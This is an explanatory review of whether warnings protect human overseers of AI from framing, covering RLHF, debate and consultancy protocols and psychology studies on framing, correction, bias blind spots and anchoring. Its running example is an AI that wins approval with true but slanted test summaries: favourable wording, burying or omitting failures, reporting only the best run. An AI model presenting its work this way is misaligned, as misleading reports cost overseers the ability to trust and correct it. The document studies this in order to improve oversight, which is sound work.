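# Does forewarning protect human overseers from framing in evidence presented by AI?

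## What overseers are shown and how its presentation can mislead them

In human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), a person called the overseer approves, rejects or scores what an AI system has produced. The verdict may determine whether the work is used, or a developer may use the verdict to train the system further. Overseers increasingly judge work they could not have done unaided, often from an account that the AI system wrote. Psychologists have known for decades that the wording, order and choice of true statements can change what people decide. An easy and obvious remedy is to warn overseers of this in advance. Whether the warning protects their judgment depends on how the presentation affects them and what they can do about it once warned.

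Mistaken verdicts do lasting damage when they are used to train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models, people compare or score a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second scores highly. The first model therefore learns to include whatever swayed the people who judged its answers.

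### Supervising work that people cannot fully check

AI now writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to company figures cited in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). By mid-2026 human review had become the constraint at Anthropic, according to a news report in The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. *Comprehension Audits* also quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says he barely looks at raw code any more and describes colleagues who depend on the models "even to perceive the world".

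Researchers call the attempt to supervise such systems *scalable oversight*, a term that covers two difficulties. In 2016, Dario Amodei and his co-authors focused on people's limited attention, which means a little supervision has to cover a lot of work. Samuel Bowman and his co-authors wrote in 2022 about supervisors who lack skill, since the system may outperform people at most of what the task requires. Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of work threatens to overwhelm overseers long before its difficulty does. In either case, overseers tend to read a report on the work instead of the work itself.

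The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the fallibility of these overseers as a research problem in its own right, which it calls "systematic human error". *Cognitive Science*, a section of AISI's research agenda, describes a model that produces text, code or actions whose quality can be known in principle, even if it isn't immediately apparent. The model has more expertise in the task than the people who rate it, and their ratings shape how the model develops. But raters have idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flaws in their reasoning and moral blind spots. AISI asks how developers can design an evaluation process that minimizes these errors. Its example is a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell by reading the code whether it will run.

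Pooling overseers' verdicts is one of the ideas AISI wants tested. If a hundred overseers make random mistakes, many of the mistakes cancel out, and the pooled verdict is better than any single overseer's. But if the same flattering summary pushes all hundred the same way, the error is systematic and pooling doesn't remove it.

### Debate and consultancy

Experiments on scalable oversight often put a human overseer, called the *judge*, in one of two protocols, which are sets of fixed rules for what the judge sees and who may speak.

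*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a protocol called *debate*, in which two AI systems each answer a question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one system can win, so training pushes each to find flaws in the other's case. If the question is where to go on holiday, for example, one system, Alice, might answer Alaska and the other, Bob, might answer Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge did not need to think of either point, because each side had a reason to raise the one that helped its case.

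The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question, but they use an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, to show how much a weak judge might achieve. The analogy replaces the human with a simple program H that must finish in polynomial time (reasonably fast). Alone, H can answer only the questions in the class P. If a single AI can give H a proposed solution to check, H can settle the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify but perhaps very hard to find. If a second AI, Bob, can reply to the first, Alice, then Alice wins on a question q if she has a statement x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every reply y that Bob can make. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, best play on both sides settles everything in PSPACE, a broad class that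 includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns.

The theorem, however, allows H to be chosen to suit the problem, which isn't possible with human judges. If a human judge's verdict shifts with the phrasing of x, playing well includes finding the best phrasing. Irving and colleagues discuss a similar problem, *belief bias*, which is the tendency to rate an argument by whether it fits what one already believes. The possible remedies they mention include giving judges different instructions and teaching people to judge better, and a warning is a modest version of both.

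In *consultancy*, a single adviser argues for one of two answers without an opponent, and the judge can question the adviser before choosing. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a baseline for debate, which gave the human judges better results. The experimenters assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who simply trusted the adviser would be right only half the time. They designed this as a worst case of RLHF, where one person also faces one expert of uncertain reliability. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used a milder form, *open consultancy*, in which the AI argues for whichever answer it selects. Trusting the AI can then be a decent policy most of the time, which makes its occasional errors easier to miss.

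Consultancy is the ordinary situation. A person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is already in it, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. Debate is still mostly a research proposal, and Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading laboratory using such protocols in production.

### How true statements can move a verdict

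In a small case of consultancy, an AI system changes some software and runs 400 tests on it, of which 12 fail. It then writes a summary, which an overseer uses to decide whether to approve or reject the change. The AI could truthfully write either "97% of tests passed" or "12 failures".

A *presentation effect* is a change in the verdict caused by the wording, order, formatting or selection of the evidence, while the facts stay the same. Rules against lying do little to prevent it. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, observe that debaters who make only correct claims can still have some discretion over which claims to present, how to frame them and in what order.

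**Equivalent wording.** In the standard demonstration, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% took the certain option. A second group of 155 faced the same choice described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% took the certain option. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, so education alone does not seem to prevent it.

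They explain this by proposing that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life counts for a little less than the one before. Describing outcomes as lives saved sets the reference point at 600 dead, while describing them as deaths sets it at zero. If v is the value a person puts on an outcome, saving 200 people is worth more than a third of saving 600, or v(200) > ⅓ v(600), so people prefer the sure rescue. Each further death also counts for less, so v(−400) < ⅔ v(−600) and the sure loss feels worse than the gamble. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities.) The effect appeared even though any of the students could have subtracted 200 from 600.

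The disease problem has no correct answer, though, and an overseer's question usually does. A closer parallel is describing food as "97% fat-free" or "3% fat", which Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, classes as equivalency framing. Here people evaluate one thing instead of choosing between two risks. "97% passed" and "3% failed" are equivalent in the same way, but a reader can convert "97% passed" into "12 failures" only by knowing that there were 400 tests. Without that number, the change of wording also hides information.

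A speaker can also frame by **emphasis**, drawing attention to some considerations at the expense of others. In a study that Druckman cites, Americans tended to support government spending on the poor when they heard that it gives poor people a chance to get ahead, and to oppose it when they heard that it would raise taxes. These are different facts, not two wordings of the same fact. An AI does something similar when its summary opens with the speed gained and doesn't mention the failed tests until the fourth paragraph. Emphasis is hard to object to on principle, because a summary is largely for picking out what deserves attention, and an overseer who ignored all emphasis would lose the help of an adviser who knows what matters. Druckman concludes that people generally use frames in a competent and well-reasoned way.

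**Order and layout.** Survey researchers once asked Americans whether the United States should admit reporters from Communist newspapers, and 36% agreed. Agreement rose to 73% when the researchers first asked whether a Communist country should admit American reporters. Druckman, who recounts the example, places it closer to emphasis than to equivalent wording because the earlier question brings fairness to mind. The categories overlap. Order can still matter when the evidence is identical. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), human judges of AI debates about detective stories were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In a test report, layout includes whether the 12 failures appear at the top in their own table or in the last rows of a list of 400.

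**Selection.** Finally, an adviser can leave things out. The AI might describe only three of the 12 failures, all trivial, or run the tests several times and report only the best run. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges could not read the story in dispute and saw only the passages that the debaters or consultants chose to quote, at most about 1.8% of an average story in each round. Selection also leaves a reader with less to work with. An overseer who sees "97% passed" can work out that 3% failed, but an overseer who sees three failures described can't work out what the other nine were.

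### What a warning would have to achieve

*Forewarning* means telling people, before they see a message, that it may try to influence or mislead them. For the test report, a line above the summary might say, "The system that wrote this may have presented the results favourably." *Inoculation* adds practice on weakened examples of the misleading technique. The overseer might first work through a few slanted test reports and learn where the slant lay. Both are forms of *debiasing*, which is any measure meant to reduce a systematic error of judgment. Some debiasing changes the procedure instead of warning or training the person, for instance by requiring every summary to give the number of tests, the number of failures and a list of what failed.

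The warning has to be vague about motive, because the overseer does not know what kind of system wrote the summary. An honest AI might write "97% passed" because engineers usually report pass rates, a careless one because similar summaries won approval during training, and an adversarial one because one of the 12 failures would get the change rejected. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, makes the careless case especially plausible, because a system that learned from human verdicts may have no notion of truth apart from the answers people prefer, and so can mislead without intending to.

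Because of this uncertainty, an overseer who distrusts every summary will reject sound changes as well as faulty ones. Suppose she reads 100 summaries, 50 about sound changes and 50 about faulty ones. Without a warning, she approves 45 of the sound changes and 30 of the faulty ones, so 65 of her verdicts are correct. After a warning, she approves 20 sound changes and 5 faulty ones. The warning would look very effective in a study that counted only faulty approvals, but she still has 65 correct verdicts because she now rejects 30 sound changes instead of 5. The warning has changed her *response bias*, which is her general readiness to accept or reject, without improving her *discrimination*, which is her ability to tell sound evidence from misleading evidence. If she had still approved 45 sound changes but only 15 faulty ones, she would have had 80 correct verdicts, and the warning would have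 been useful. Where one faulty approval could be catastrophic, the extra caution may be worthwhile, but a manager could get the same caution by telling her to approve fewer changes.

An overseer's verdicts can become less sensitive to wording without becoming more accurate. An overseer who rejects everything, for example, is unaffected by framing. Liu and colleagues separated influence from correctness by applying the same rhetorical devices sometimes to the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes to the side accusing an innocent suspect. Verdicts shifted towards the embellished side by 8.6 percentage points on average, so some of the persuasion moved judges towards the truth. A judge who learned only to resist the rhetoric would have avoided the harm but also lost this help.

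Whether the overseer should approve the change depends on whether the 12 failures in the test report existed before it and whether they affect anything users rely on. A warning protects her if it makes her more likely to approve when the failures are harmless and to reject when they are serious, whichever of the two true sentences the AI wrote.

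## The steps a warned person must complete to correct a judgment

An overseer who reads and believes the one-line warning above the test report still has to use it to reach a better verdict. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke described what that takes in a 1994 review of *mental contamination*, their term for an unwanted judgment, emotion or action that comes from mental processes a person is unaware of or cannot control.

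*Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke, 2002) gives the example of Ms. Green, a partner in a law firm who interviews a young African-American lawyer. She finds him arrogant and not especially brilliant and argues against hiring him, but she wonders whether his race influenced her. She can't tell by introspection, because she can observe her impression but not how it formed. An overseer who feels that a software change is probably fine has the same difficulty.

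### Wilson and Brekke's four steps

According to Wilson and Brekke, a person can correct a judgment only if she notices the unwanted influence, wants to correct for it, knows its direction and size, and can adjust her judgment by that amount. A warning helps much more with some of these steps than with others.

Forewarning helps most with noticing bias, though only in a general way. It tells the overseer that the summary may be slanted, but not whether this particular summary is or which sentence slants it. *Sources of Mental Contamination* (2000) treats noticing as a matter of tracing where a thought came from, and proposes that contamination is more likely when its source resembles the source of the thing being judged. A stranger's remark about the AI would be fairly easy to keep separate from the test results. The slant in "97% of tests passed" is harder to separate because the same four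 words also contain the evidence.

A warning may also make an overseer want to correct her judgment, if she cares about getting the verdict right. Money can strengthen that motivation. In the two experiments in Li and Fan's *Bias in Algorithm‐Assisted Decision‐Making*, rewarding people for identifying and correcting an algorithm's biased predictions reduced bias. Those participants had a definite target, however, and a reward for finding slant helps less when the overseer has no way to find it.

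A general warning fails at the step where the overseer must know the direction and size of the bias. If the line above the test report mentions a favourable presentation, she has the direction but not the size. She can't easily work out the size herself, because she would need to know what she would have thought if the AI had written "12 failures" instead, and she has already read the other version.

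The last step is the adjustment itself, and even a person who knows exactly what to disregard may fail to disregard it. In eight experiments, Marks and Arkes (2010), in *The effects of mental contamination on the hindsight bias*, told people to set aside information they had learned. (*Hindsight bias* is the tendency, once people know how something turned out, to think they would have predicted it.) Their success depended on whether they mixed up where their knowledge had come from, which is called *source confusion*. An overseer who has absorbed the summary into her general understanding of the change may no longer be able to tell which part of that understanding to discard.

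Later work on prejudice has kept most of this list. *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail*, a review of anti-bias training, lists three ingredients: motivation to control bias, awareness that control is needed, and the ability to regulate one's responses.

Wilson and Brekke describe the results of forewarning studies as "seemingly contradictory" in a passage quoted at length in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010). In some studies awareness eliminated the contamination, while in others people corrected too little, too much, or not at all. The four steps are consistent with all of these results, which is both a strength and a weakness. Someone who corrected too little may have underestimated the influence or may have been unable to remove it, and a researcher can't tell which from the verdict alone. To predict a warning's effect, a researcher has to know what the warned person believes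 about the influence.

### Correcting by one's own theory of the bias

In the *flexible correction model*, which Duane Wegener and Richard Petty developed in the 1990s, people correct for the bias they think is present, whatever the actual bias is. *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty, Wegener and White, 1998) lists the conditions for correction. A person must be motivated and able to search for bias, find a possible source of it, have or form a theory of its direction and size, and be motivated and able to correct the judgment using that theory.

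A person with a wrong theory of the bias will correct her judgment wrongly. If she overestimates the bias, she will *overcorrect* and end up with an error in the opposite direction. If she corrects for a bias that isn't there, she creates one, and if she has the direction backwards, she makes the existing bias worse. For example, an overseer might believe that AI systems exaggerate small problems to seem careful. If she reads a flattering summary with that theory in mind, a warning about slanted reports will make her more lenient.

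People sometimes overcorrect even in ordinary judgments. They usually rate a stranger as kinder if an experimenter has first brought the idea of kindness to mind. Wilson and Brekke, in passages reproduced by Econlib, report that when people realize the idea came to mind for an arbitrary reason, they often rate the stranger as less kind than they normally would. *Overcorrection* describes a study of two job candidates. Each had two positive letters of recommendation, and the second also had a negative letter that turned out to be irrelevant. Participants rated the second candidate higher, apparently because they corrected too much for the negative letter.

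Petty and colleagues tested the model on persuasion, which is closer to an overseer's situation. In their first experiment, 120 students at Ohio State University read a speech that gave either four strong or four weak arguments for making final-year students pass comprehensive exams. Beforehand, they read an interview in which the speaker, who had worked at the rival University of Michigan, either praised or insulted Ohio State students. Just before giving their opinions of the exams, half the students read an instruction not to let anything other than the speech, such as their opinion of the speaker, influence their ratings.

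The researchers put opinions on a scale with an average of about zero. Without the instruction, students who had read the likeable speaker favoured the exams more (0.18) than students who had read the dislikeable one (−0.35), but the difference was only marginally significant. With the instruction, the order reversed slightly, with scores of −0.07 for the likeable speaker and 0.23 for the dislikeable one. Most of the change came from students who had disliked the speaker and now corrected for their dislike.

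In the same experiment, students who read strong arguments favoured the exams more than students who read weak ones (0.29 against −0.29), and the instruction made no detectable difference to this gap. This result matters more for oversight than the first. The instruction changed how much weight students gave the speaker (correction) but did not detectably improve how well they told strong arguments from weak ones (discrimination). However, the instruction came after the speech, so it could not have changed how students read it. Petty and colleagues note this limit, and a warning placed above a summary might do better.

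In the second experiment, some students corrected for a bias they hardly had. All 56 students read the strong arguments. The attentive group was told that the exams might begin the following year, which gave them a reason to pay attention, and had to remember only a single digit while reading. The distracted group was told that the exams were ten years away and had to remember a seven-digit number. On a scale from −16 to +16, distracted students who received no instruction were much more favourable when they liked the speaker (12.14 against 6.00), while liking made little difference among attentive students who received no instruction (9.00 against 8.43).

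An instruction to judge the issue on its merits shifted both groups in much the same way. Across both groups, it raised support among readers of the dislikeable speaker from 7.21 to 11.64 and lowered it, though not significantly, among readers of the likeable one, from 10.57 to 9.29. The attentive students had little to correct but corrected anyway, so the dislikeable speaker became the more persuasive of the two. With about seven students in each condition, the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the pattern fits the model's prediction and suggests that a warning could distort the verdicts of overseers who were already reading carefully.

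People may also fail to correct a judgment because they do not want to. Halfway through the second experiment, Michigan's football team beat a previously undefeated Ohio State for the second year running. Students in the sessions after the match, which the researchers analysed separately, reported trying less hard to ignore their feelings about the speaker (4.9 on an 11-point scale, against 7.5 before the defeat), and the instruction had no effect on their opinions. Petty and colleagues suspect that people may not correct for a strong feeling that seems justified to them. The researchers did not randomly assign students to sessions before or after the match, so this evidence is suggestive at most. Still, an overseer who has had months of good results from a system may well regard her trust in it as justified.

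### Why people apply a warning to others first

An overseer can also believe a warning but conclude that it applies only to other people. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases and asked them to rate, from 1 to 9, how strongly they and the average American showed each one. The students gave themselves an average of 5.31 and the average American 6.75. Stanford students may have reasons to think they are more analytical than the average American, so the researchers asked another class to compare themselves with their own classmates. The gap was smaller, with students rating themselves 5.05 and their classmates 5.85 on average.

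Their next study came close to testing a warning directly. They asked 91 students to rate themselves against other Stanford students on qualities such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 of them rated themselves better than average overall. On the next page the students read that 70–80% of people do this. The researchers then asked the students how an objective measure would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 (24%) said it would be less flattering than their own ratings. Another 63% thought their ratings were accurate, and 13% thought they had been too modest.

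Any one of those students might have been right, since some people are more dependable than their peers. The answers look implausible only across the whole group. An overseer who reads that people tend to approve flattering reports can reason the same way, accepting that the tendency is real but concluding that this report happens to be good.

In a third study, pairs of strangers took a supposed test of social intelligence and received fake scores, one high and one low. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the person with the high score rated the test more valid than the person with the low score did. After reading a description of this self-serving tendency, participants from those pairs said the score had influenced their partner's rating more than their own (4.30 versus 3.57 on a 7-point scale). The gap was smaller and not statistically significant when the question only named the tendency instead of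 describing the influence.

Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, attributes the bias blind spot to two habits, as well as the wish to think well of oneself. People look for their own bias by introspection, but bias mostly operates outside awareness, so they find none. They also assume their perceptions directly reflect reality, so anyone who disagrees looks biased to them. Both habits would persist after a warning. The overseer would check her reasoning for the influence of the flattering summary, find only the fact that 97% of the tests passed, and be reassured.

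Pronin and colleagues found no blind spot for procrastination, fear of public speaking or the *planning fallacy* (underestimating how long one's own work will take), all of which people tend to discover in themselves sooner or later. In a survey of 76 airport travellers, people rated themselves less susceptible than other travellers only to biases that tend to stay hidden. Those biases were mostly also the embarrassing ones, so the survey can't fully separate the effect of concealment from that of embarrassment. If concealment is part of the cause, overseers might more readily apply a warning to themselves after seeing some of their own approvals go wrong. But Pronin and colleagues add, from their own experience of missed deadlines, that admitting to the planning fallacy afterwards doesn't seem to stop people repeating it.

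Research on the mass media has found much the same thing. Davison proposed the *third-person effect* in 1983, and *Media Exposure and Third-Person Perception* (2021) describes it as the tendency to think that mass communication influences other people more than oneself. *Understanding the third-person perception* (Sun, Pan and Shen, 2008) combined 372 effect sizes from 106 studies and found the tendency robust across research methods. Its size depended partly on how desirable the influence seemed, and people are especially reluctant to admit to an influence they consider harmful. A warning that a report may be misleading presents the report's influence as harmful, which could make the overseer less willing to see that influence in herself.

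These studies measure what people believe about influence, and a gap between self and others could arise because people exaggerate how gullible others are. The studies give a reason to expect that a warned overseer will often underestimate how much the framing has affected her judgment, but they don't establish that she will leave her verdict unchanged. The experiments on overcorrection show that she can also overestimate the effect.

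### How much a uniform correction can achieve

A simple model describes how these errors affect the verdict. Let t be the true quality of a piece of work, in points out of 100, and let b be the number of points by which the presentation raises the verdict. Without a warning, the overseer's verdict is t + b. With one, she subtracts a guess g, so her verdict is t + b − g and her error is b − g. An overseer with a complete blind spot has g = 0, and one who overcorrects has g larger than b. The attentive students in the exam experiment overcorrected, since they made a noticeable correction even though their b was close to zero.

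Now suppose half of all reports are honest (b = 0) and presentation pushes the other half up by 10 points (b = 10). The overseer can't tell which are which, so she subtracts the same g from all of them. Her mean squared error, a standard measure that penalizes large mistakes heavily, is

½(0 − g)² + ½(10 − g)² = 25 + (g − 5)².

Suppose half the reports push an overseer's ratings up by 10 points, the other half are honest and leave her ratings exactly right, and she can't tell which are which. Without correction, her mean squared error is 50. The best she can do is subtract 5 points from every rating, which lowers it to 25. She then rates the honest reports 5 points too low and the pushed ones 5 points too high, so her errors average zero, but she now misjudges every report instead of half of them.

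Even accurate information about the size of the slant can be useless to an overseer. If she is correctly told that slanted reports gain 10 points, and she subtracts 10 from every report's score, slanted or not, her mean squared error goes back up to 50, the same as without the warning. If she subtracts more than 10, she is less accurate than she would have been without it.

How much a warning helps depends on how common slanted reports are. Suppose each slanted report shifts a judgment by 10 points. If nine in ten reports are slanted, the best uniform correction is 9 points, and it reduces the mean squared error from 90 to 9. If only one in ten is slanted, the best correction is 1 point, and it reduces the error from 10 to 9. A study that gives every participant a slanted message is an extreme version of the first case, so its results may overstate how much a warning helps when slanted reports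 are less common.

Even the best uniform correction leaves honest and pushed reports ranked in the same order. Suppose an honest report describes work worth 62 points, a pushed report describes work worth 56, and the pass mark is 60. An unwarned overseer scores them 62 and 66 and approves both, making one mistake. If she subtracts 5 from each score, she gets 57 and 61, so she rejects the good work and approves the bad, making two mistakes. Subtracting 5 from every score would give better results for other pairs of reports, but it always has the same effect as raising the pass mark to 65. In signal detection theory, the usual mathematics for such decisions, this is a change in response bias alone. Axt and Lai draw a related distinction in *Reducing Discrimination* for unequal treatment of social groups, where an intervention can change which group the errors favour without reducing their number.

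When people compare two answers instead of scoring each one, as they often do in RLHF, a uniform correction has no effect. If the overseer subtracts g from both answers, the pushed answer keeps its 10-point advantage, and the model in training learns from the same preferences as before.

To do better, the overseer must be able to tell, at least some of the time, which reports are pushed. If she could always tell, she would subtract 10 points from those and nothing from the others, and her error would be zero. If she were right 80% of the time, she should subtract 8 points from the reports she suspects and 2 from the rest, and her mean squared error would fall to 16. At 60% it would be 24, hardly better than the 25 she could get by subtracting the same amount from every report. At 60% she would also have to make only partial corrections. If she subtracted the full 10 points from the reports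 she suspected and nothing from the rest, her error would be 40.

A warning printed above every report is the same for honest and slanted reports, so an overseer can tell them apart only by using the reports themselves or something she can check them against. A missing total might be a clue if honest systems usually gave the number of tests and slanted ones usually left it out. If honest systems also routinely write "97% passed" without the total, she will have to open the test log.

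## Experiments that warn people about wording, anchors and withdrawn evidence

Several researchers have given people warnings much like the line above the test report and then measured their judgments. In a few small experiments, warnings removed most of the effect of favourable wording. But they have done very little to reduce the influence of irrelevant numbers, and they only partly stop people from relying on withdrawn information.

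### Wording

The experiment closest to the test report comes from accounting. Septiari and Goedono (2020), in *Impact of Warning Messages on the Reliance Level on Decision Aids*, asked 78 people at an Indonesian university to act as auditors. Only 13 were on a professional accounting programme, and the rest were undergraduates. They estimated how much of the money owed to a company would never be paid. Management's figure was 600,000 rupiah, and the case materials pointed to about 700,000. After a first estimate, each participant saw a recommendation of 750,000 from the audit firm's decision aid and could revise the estimate. Some read that the aid was correct in 8 cases out of 10, and others that it was wrong in 2 out of 10.

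The researchers scored reliance from 0, for people who kept their own estimate, to 1, for people who moved all the way to the aid's. Without a warning, reliance averaged 0.42 after the favourable description and 0.13 after the unfavourable one. Other participants read a warning just before their final estimate. The weak warning said in general that the way information is described can bias a decision. The strong warning said that the information about this aid's reliability was worded positively (or negatively) and might affect their choice. With the weak warning, reliance averaged 0.19 after the favourable description and 0.17 after the unfavourable one. With the strong warning, the averages were 0.20 and 0.15.

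A gap of 0.29 therefore shrank to 0.05 or less, and the vague warning did as well as the specific one. But each of the six groups had only 12 to 14 people. With the two warning groups combined, the remaining gap is 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.09 to 0.14, so nearly half the original effect could have survived. The study also began with 104 participants and excluded 26 who failed its checks, which included whether people had registered the warning as intended. The excluded participants reportedly did not differ from the others. Still, the checks were likely to remove people who skim past a warning, as an overseer might.

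Nearly all the change came from people who had read the favourable description. Their reliance fell to about the level of people who had read the unfavourable one, but the experiment doesn't show that this lower level was right. An aid that is correct in 80% of cases may well warrant reliance above 0.2. An overseer who reacted the same way would treat "97% passed" like "3% failed", which would improve her verdicts only if she had been too trusting before.

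Warnings had a more modest effect in an earlier experiment on online shopping, by Cheng and Wu in 2010. According to Septiari and Goedono, the strong warning worked better than the weak one, but even the strong one only reduced the effect of framing on shoppers' attitudes. Septiari and Goedono suggest that the results differ because auditors face more risk and pressure than shoppers and so consider each piece of information more carefully. Participants in their own experiment had read that a serious misstatement would bring a 95% chance of a lawsuit. But when they repeated the experiment with another 30 students and left out the lawsuit, the results were much the same. Thirty people is too few to rule out an effect of the stakes, but the result doesn't support the idea that high stakes made the warnings work.

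Another approach is to highlight the words that frame an issue. Baumer, Polletta and colleagues (2015), in *A Simple Intervention to Reduce Framing Effects*, started from an earlier finding that American Republicans were less likely to believe in "global warming" than in "climate change". They asked half of their online participants whether the world's temperature had been "going up", a phenomenon called global warming, and the other half whether it had been "changing", a phenomenon called climate change. Within each half, some people read a short explanation of how frames shape debate before seeing the question with these phrases highlighted.

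The effect of the wording appeared among the 69 conservatives in a sample of 248. Without highlighting, 43% of the conservatives asked about global warming believed in it, against 63% of those asked about climate change. With highlighting, the two groups' average belief was almost identical, at 5.31 and 5.36 on a seven-point scale. Most of the change was among conservatives asked about global warming, who averaged only 3.82 without highlighting. However, each condition had only about 17 conservatives, and the result was weaker on a second question, about the government's responsibility for dealing with the problem. On that question, highlighting raised conservatives' scores whichever term they had read, and it did not significantly narrow the gap between the terms.

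The two terms also differ in meaning, since climate change covers more than a rise in average temperature. Choosing between them is framing by emphasis, which Druckman had expected to influence even people who think carefully, because they can still decide that the emphasized consideration matters most. Baumer and colleagues suggest that highlighting led people to imagine other ways of putting the question, or at least to notice that other ways existed. They did not tell anyone which view the wording favored, but they did know which words to highlight. Someone overseeing an AI system would first need a person or another system to find the slanted phrases.

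### Thinking harder

Perhaps these warnings worked only because they made people think more. The timings from the climate experiment give little support to this idea. People who saw the highlighting took 124 seconds to answer the opinion questions and the others took 113, a difference that could easily be chance. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) provide more direct evidence in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*. They gave 365 Princeton students up to seven framing problems, showed each student only one wording of each problem, and required half of them to explain their choices. They also measured each student's *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking.

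The wording affected all seven problems. In the disease problem from the first section, 28% chose the gamble when they read about lives saved and 68% when they read about deaths. In a choice between cancer treatments, 27% preferred radiation to surgery when they saw survival rates and 51% when they saw death rates. Neither having to explain a choice nor enjoying thinking consistently changed the effect of the wording. Only one of the 28 statistical interactions that the researchers examined was significant, and it was the opposite of a protective effect, because wording swayed people who had to justify their choice of cancer treatment but not people who didn't.

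In a second study, 292 students answered both versions of the disease problem, about 50 minutes apart. The wording influenced first answers equally among students with a high need for cognition and the others. However, 79% of those with a high need for cognition made the same choice both times, compared with 65% of the others. They were better at noticing that they had seen the problem before, and they then stood by an answer that the first wording had helped to produce. An overseer can likewise stand by a verdict that she reached because of a flattering summary.

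Thomas and Millar (2011), in *Reducing the framing effect in older and younger adults*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They gave 272 people 48 choices between a sure amount of money and a gamble. They told one group to think like a scientist and use logic, and the other to think like a gambler and follow gut feelings. Younger adults told to follow their gut took the gamble 43% of the time when the choice was about gains and 52% when it was about losses, and older adults did so 39% and 53% of the time. In the group told to use logic, the difference disappeared (45% and 45% for younger adults, 48% and 47% for older adults).

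No group received neutral instructions, so the advice to follow gut feelings may have created some of the difference. In an earlier experiment by Thomas and Millar with 240 people, participants either did simple multiplications, such as 20% of $200, between rounds of choices or recalled amounts from the previous round. The framing effect appeared only among people doing the memory task, which may itself have used up attention they needed for the choices.

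The results are consistent with LeBoeuf and Shafir's if people resist framing better when they have a method that doesn't depend on the wording. Thomas and Millar's participants saw both gains and losses many times, and the sure amount always equalled the average payout of the gamble. They could multiply the prize by its probability and find that the two options were worth the same, whatever the wording. Students asked to explain a choice about surgery had no such calculation to use, and could give a good explanation based on the survival rate they had just read.

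### Irrelevant numbers

An AI system's report may also contain a number that the overseer should disregard, such as a score of 92 out of 100 that the system gives its own work. Psychologists call a number that pulls later estimates towards itself an *anchor*. Simmons (2010) lists studies in which anchors influenced property valuations and criminal sentences set by legal experts.

In 1996, psychologists at the University of Virginia reported a test of warnings about anchors. They asked 408 students who said they knew little about the subject to estimate how many physicians the local phone book listed. A control group only gave an estimate. Everyone else first received an arbitrary ID number and said whether the number of physicians was higher or lower than it. The warning came in seven versions. Some students read only that a number in one's head can influence later answers. Others read that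 large numbers raise estimates or, falsely, that large numbers lower them. The rest of those warned read that the ID number itself might raise their estimates, either before they received it, after they copied it down, after they made the comparison, or after they gave an estimate, which they could then change.

None of the warned groups' estimates differed reliably from those of the group that had an ID number and no warning. The control group, which had no ID number, gave an average estimate of 219, while groups told before the comparison that a large number would raise their estimates averaged between 487 and 539. Every group with an ID number gave significantly higher estimates than the control group.

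The students responded to the warnings, but not by enough. Those who had already given estimates, which averaged 745, lowered them significantly after the warning. Those who had read the false claim that large numbers reduce estimates averaged 641, which was higher than the correctly warned groups in a follow-up comparison. Both results fit the idea that people correct for a bias according to their own theory of it, though even the students with the right theory knew only the direction of the bias, not its size.

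The students' reports partly explain the shortfall. On a scale where 5 meant that the number had no effect, they rated its influence on themselves at 5.23 and on others at 5.53. The type of warning they had read changed their rating for others but not for themselves. Students who said the number had no effect on them still averaged 365, well above the control group. In a smaller experiment in the same series, offering a restaurant dinner for the most accurate answer didn't reduce the effect either, but it made people more confident that the number had influenced them less than others. Knowledge of the subject was the only protection found in the series, presumably because people who had it could recall an answer of their own. Overseers of a more expert system often lack such an answer.

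For a while, warnings seemed to work at least on anchors that people produce themselves. In the two experiments in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (2005), warnings and monetary rewards affected answers only when people had generated the anchor themselves. Epley and Gilovich argued that adjusting from such an anchor takes effort and that people stop too early, so a warning or a reward can push them further. For example, someone asked at what temperature vodka freezes may start from the freezing point of water, know that this is too high, and work downwards until the answer seems plausible. They proposed that an anchor supplied by someone else instead makes people think of facts that fit it. A person asked whether the telephone was invented before or after 1920 starts to think of facts that fit 1920, and extra effort does not remove those facts and may add more of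 them.

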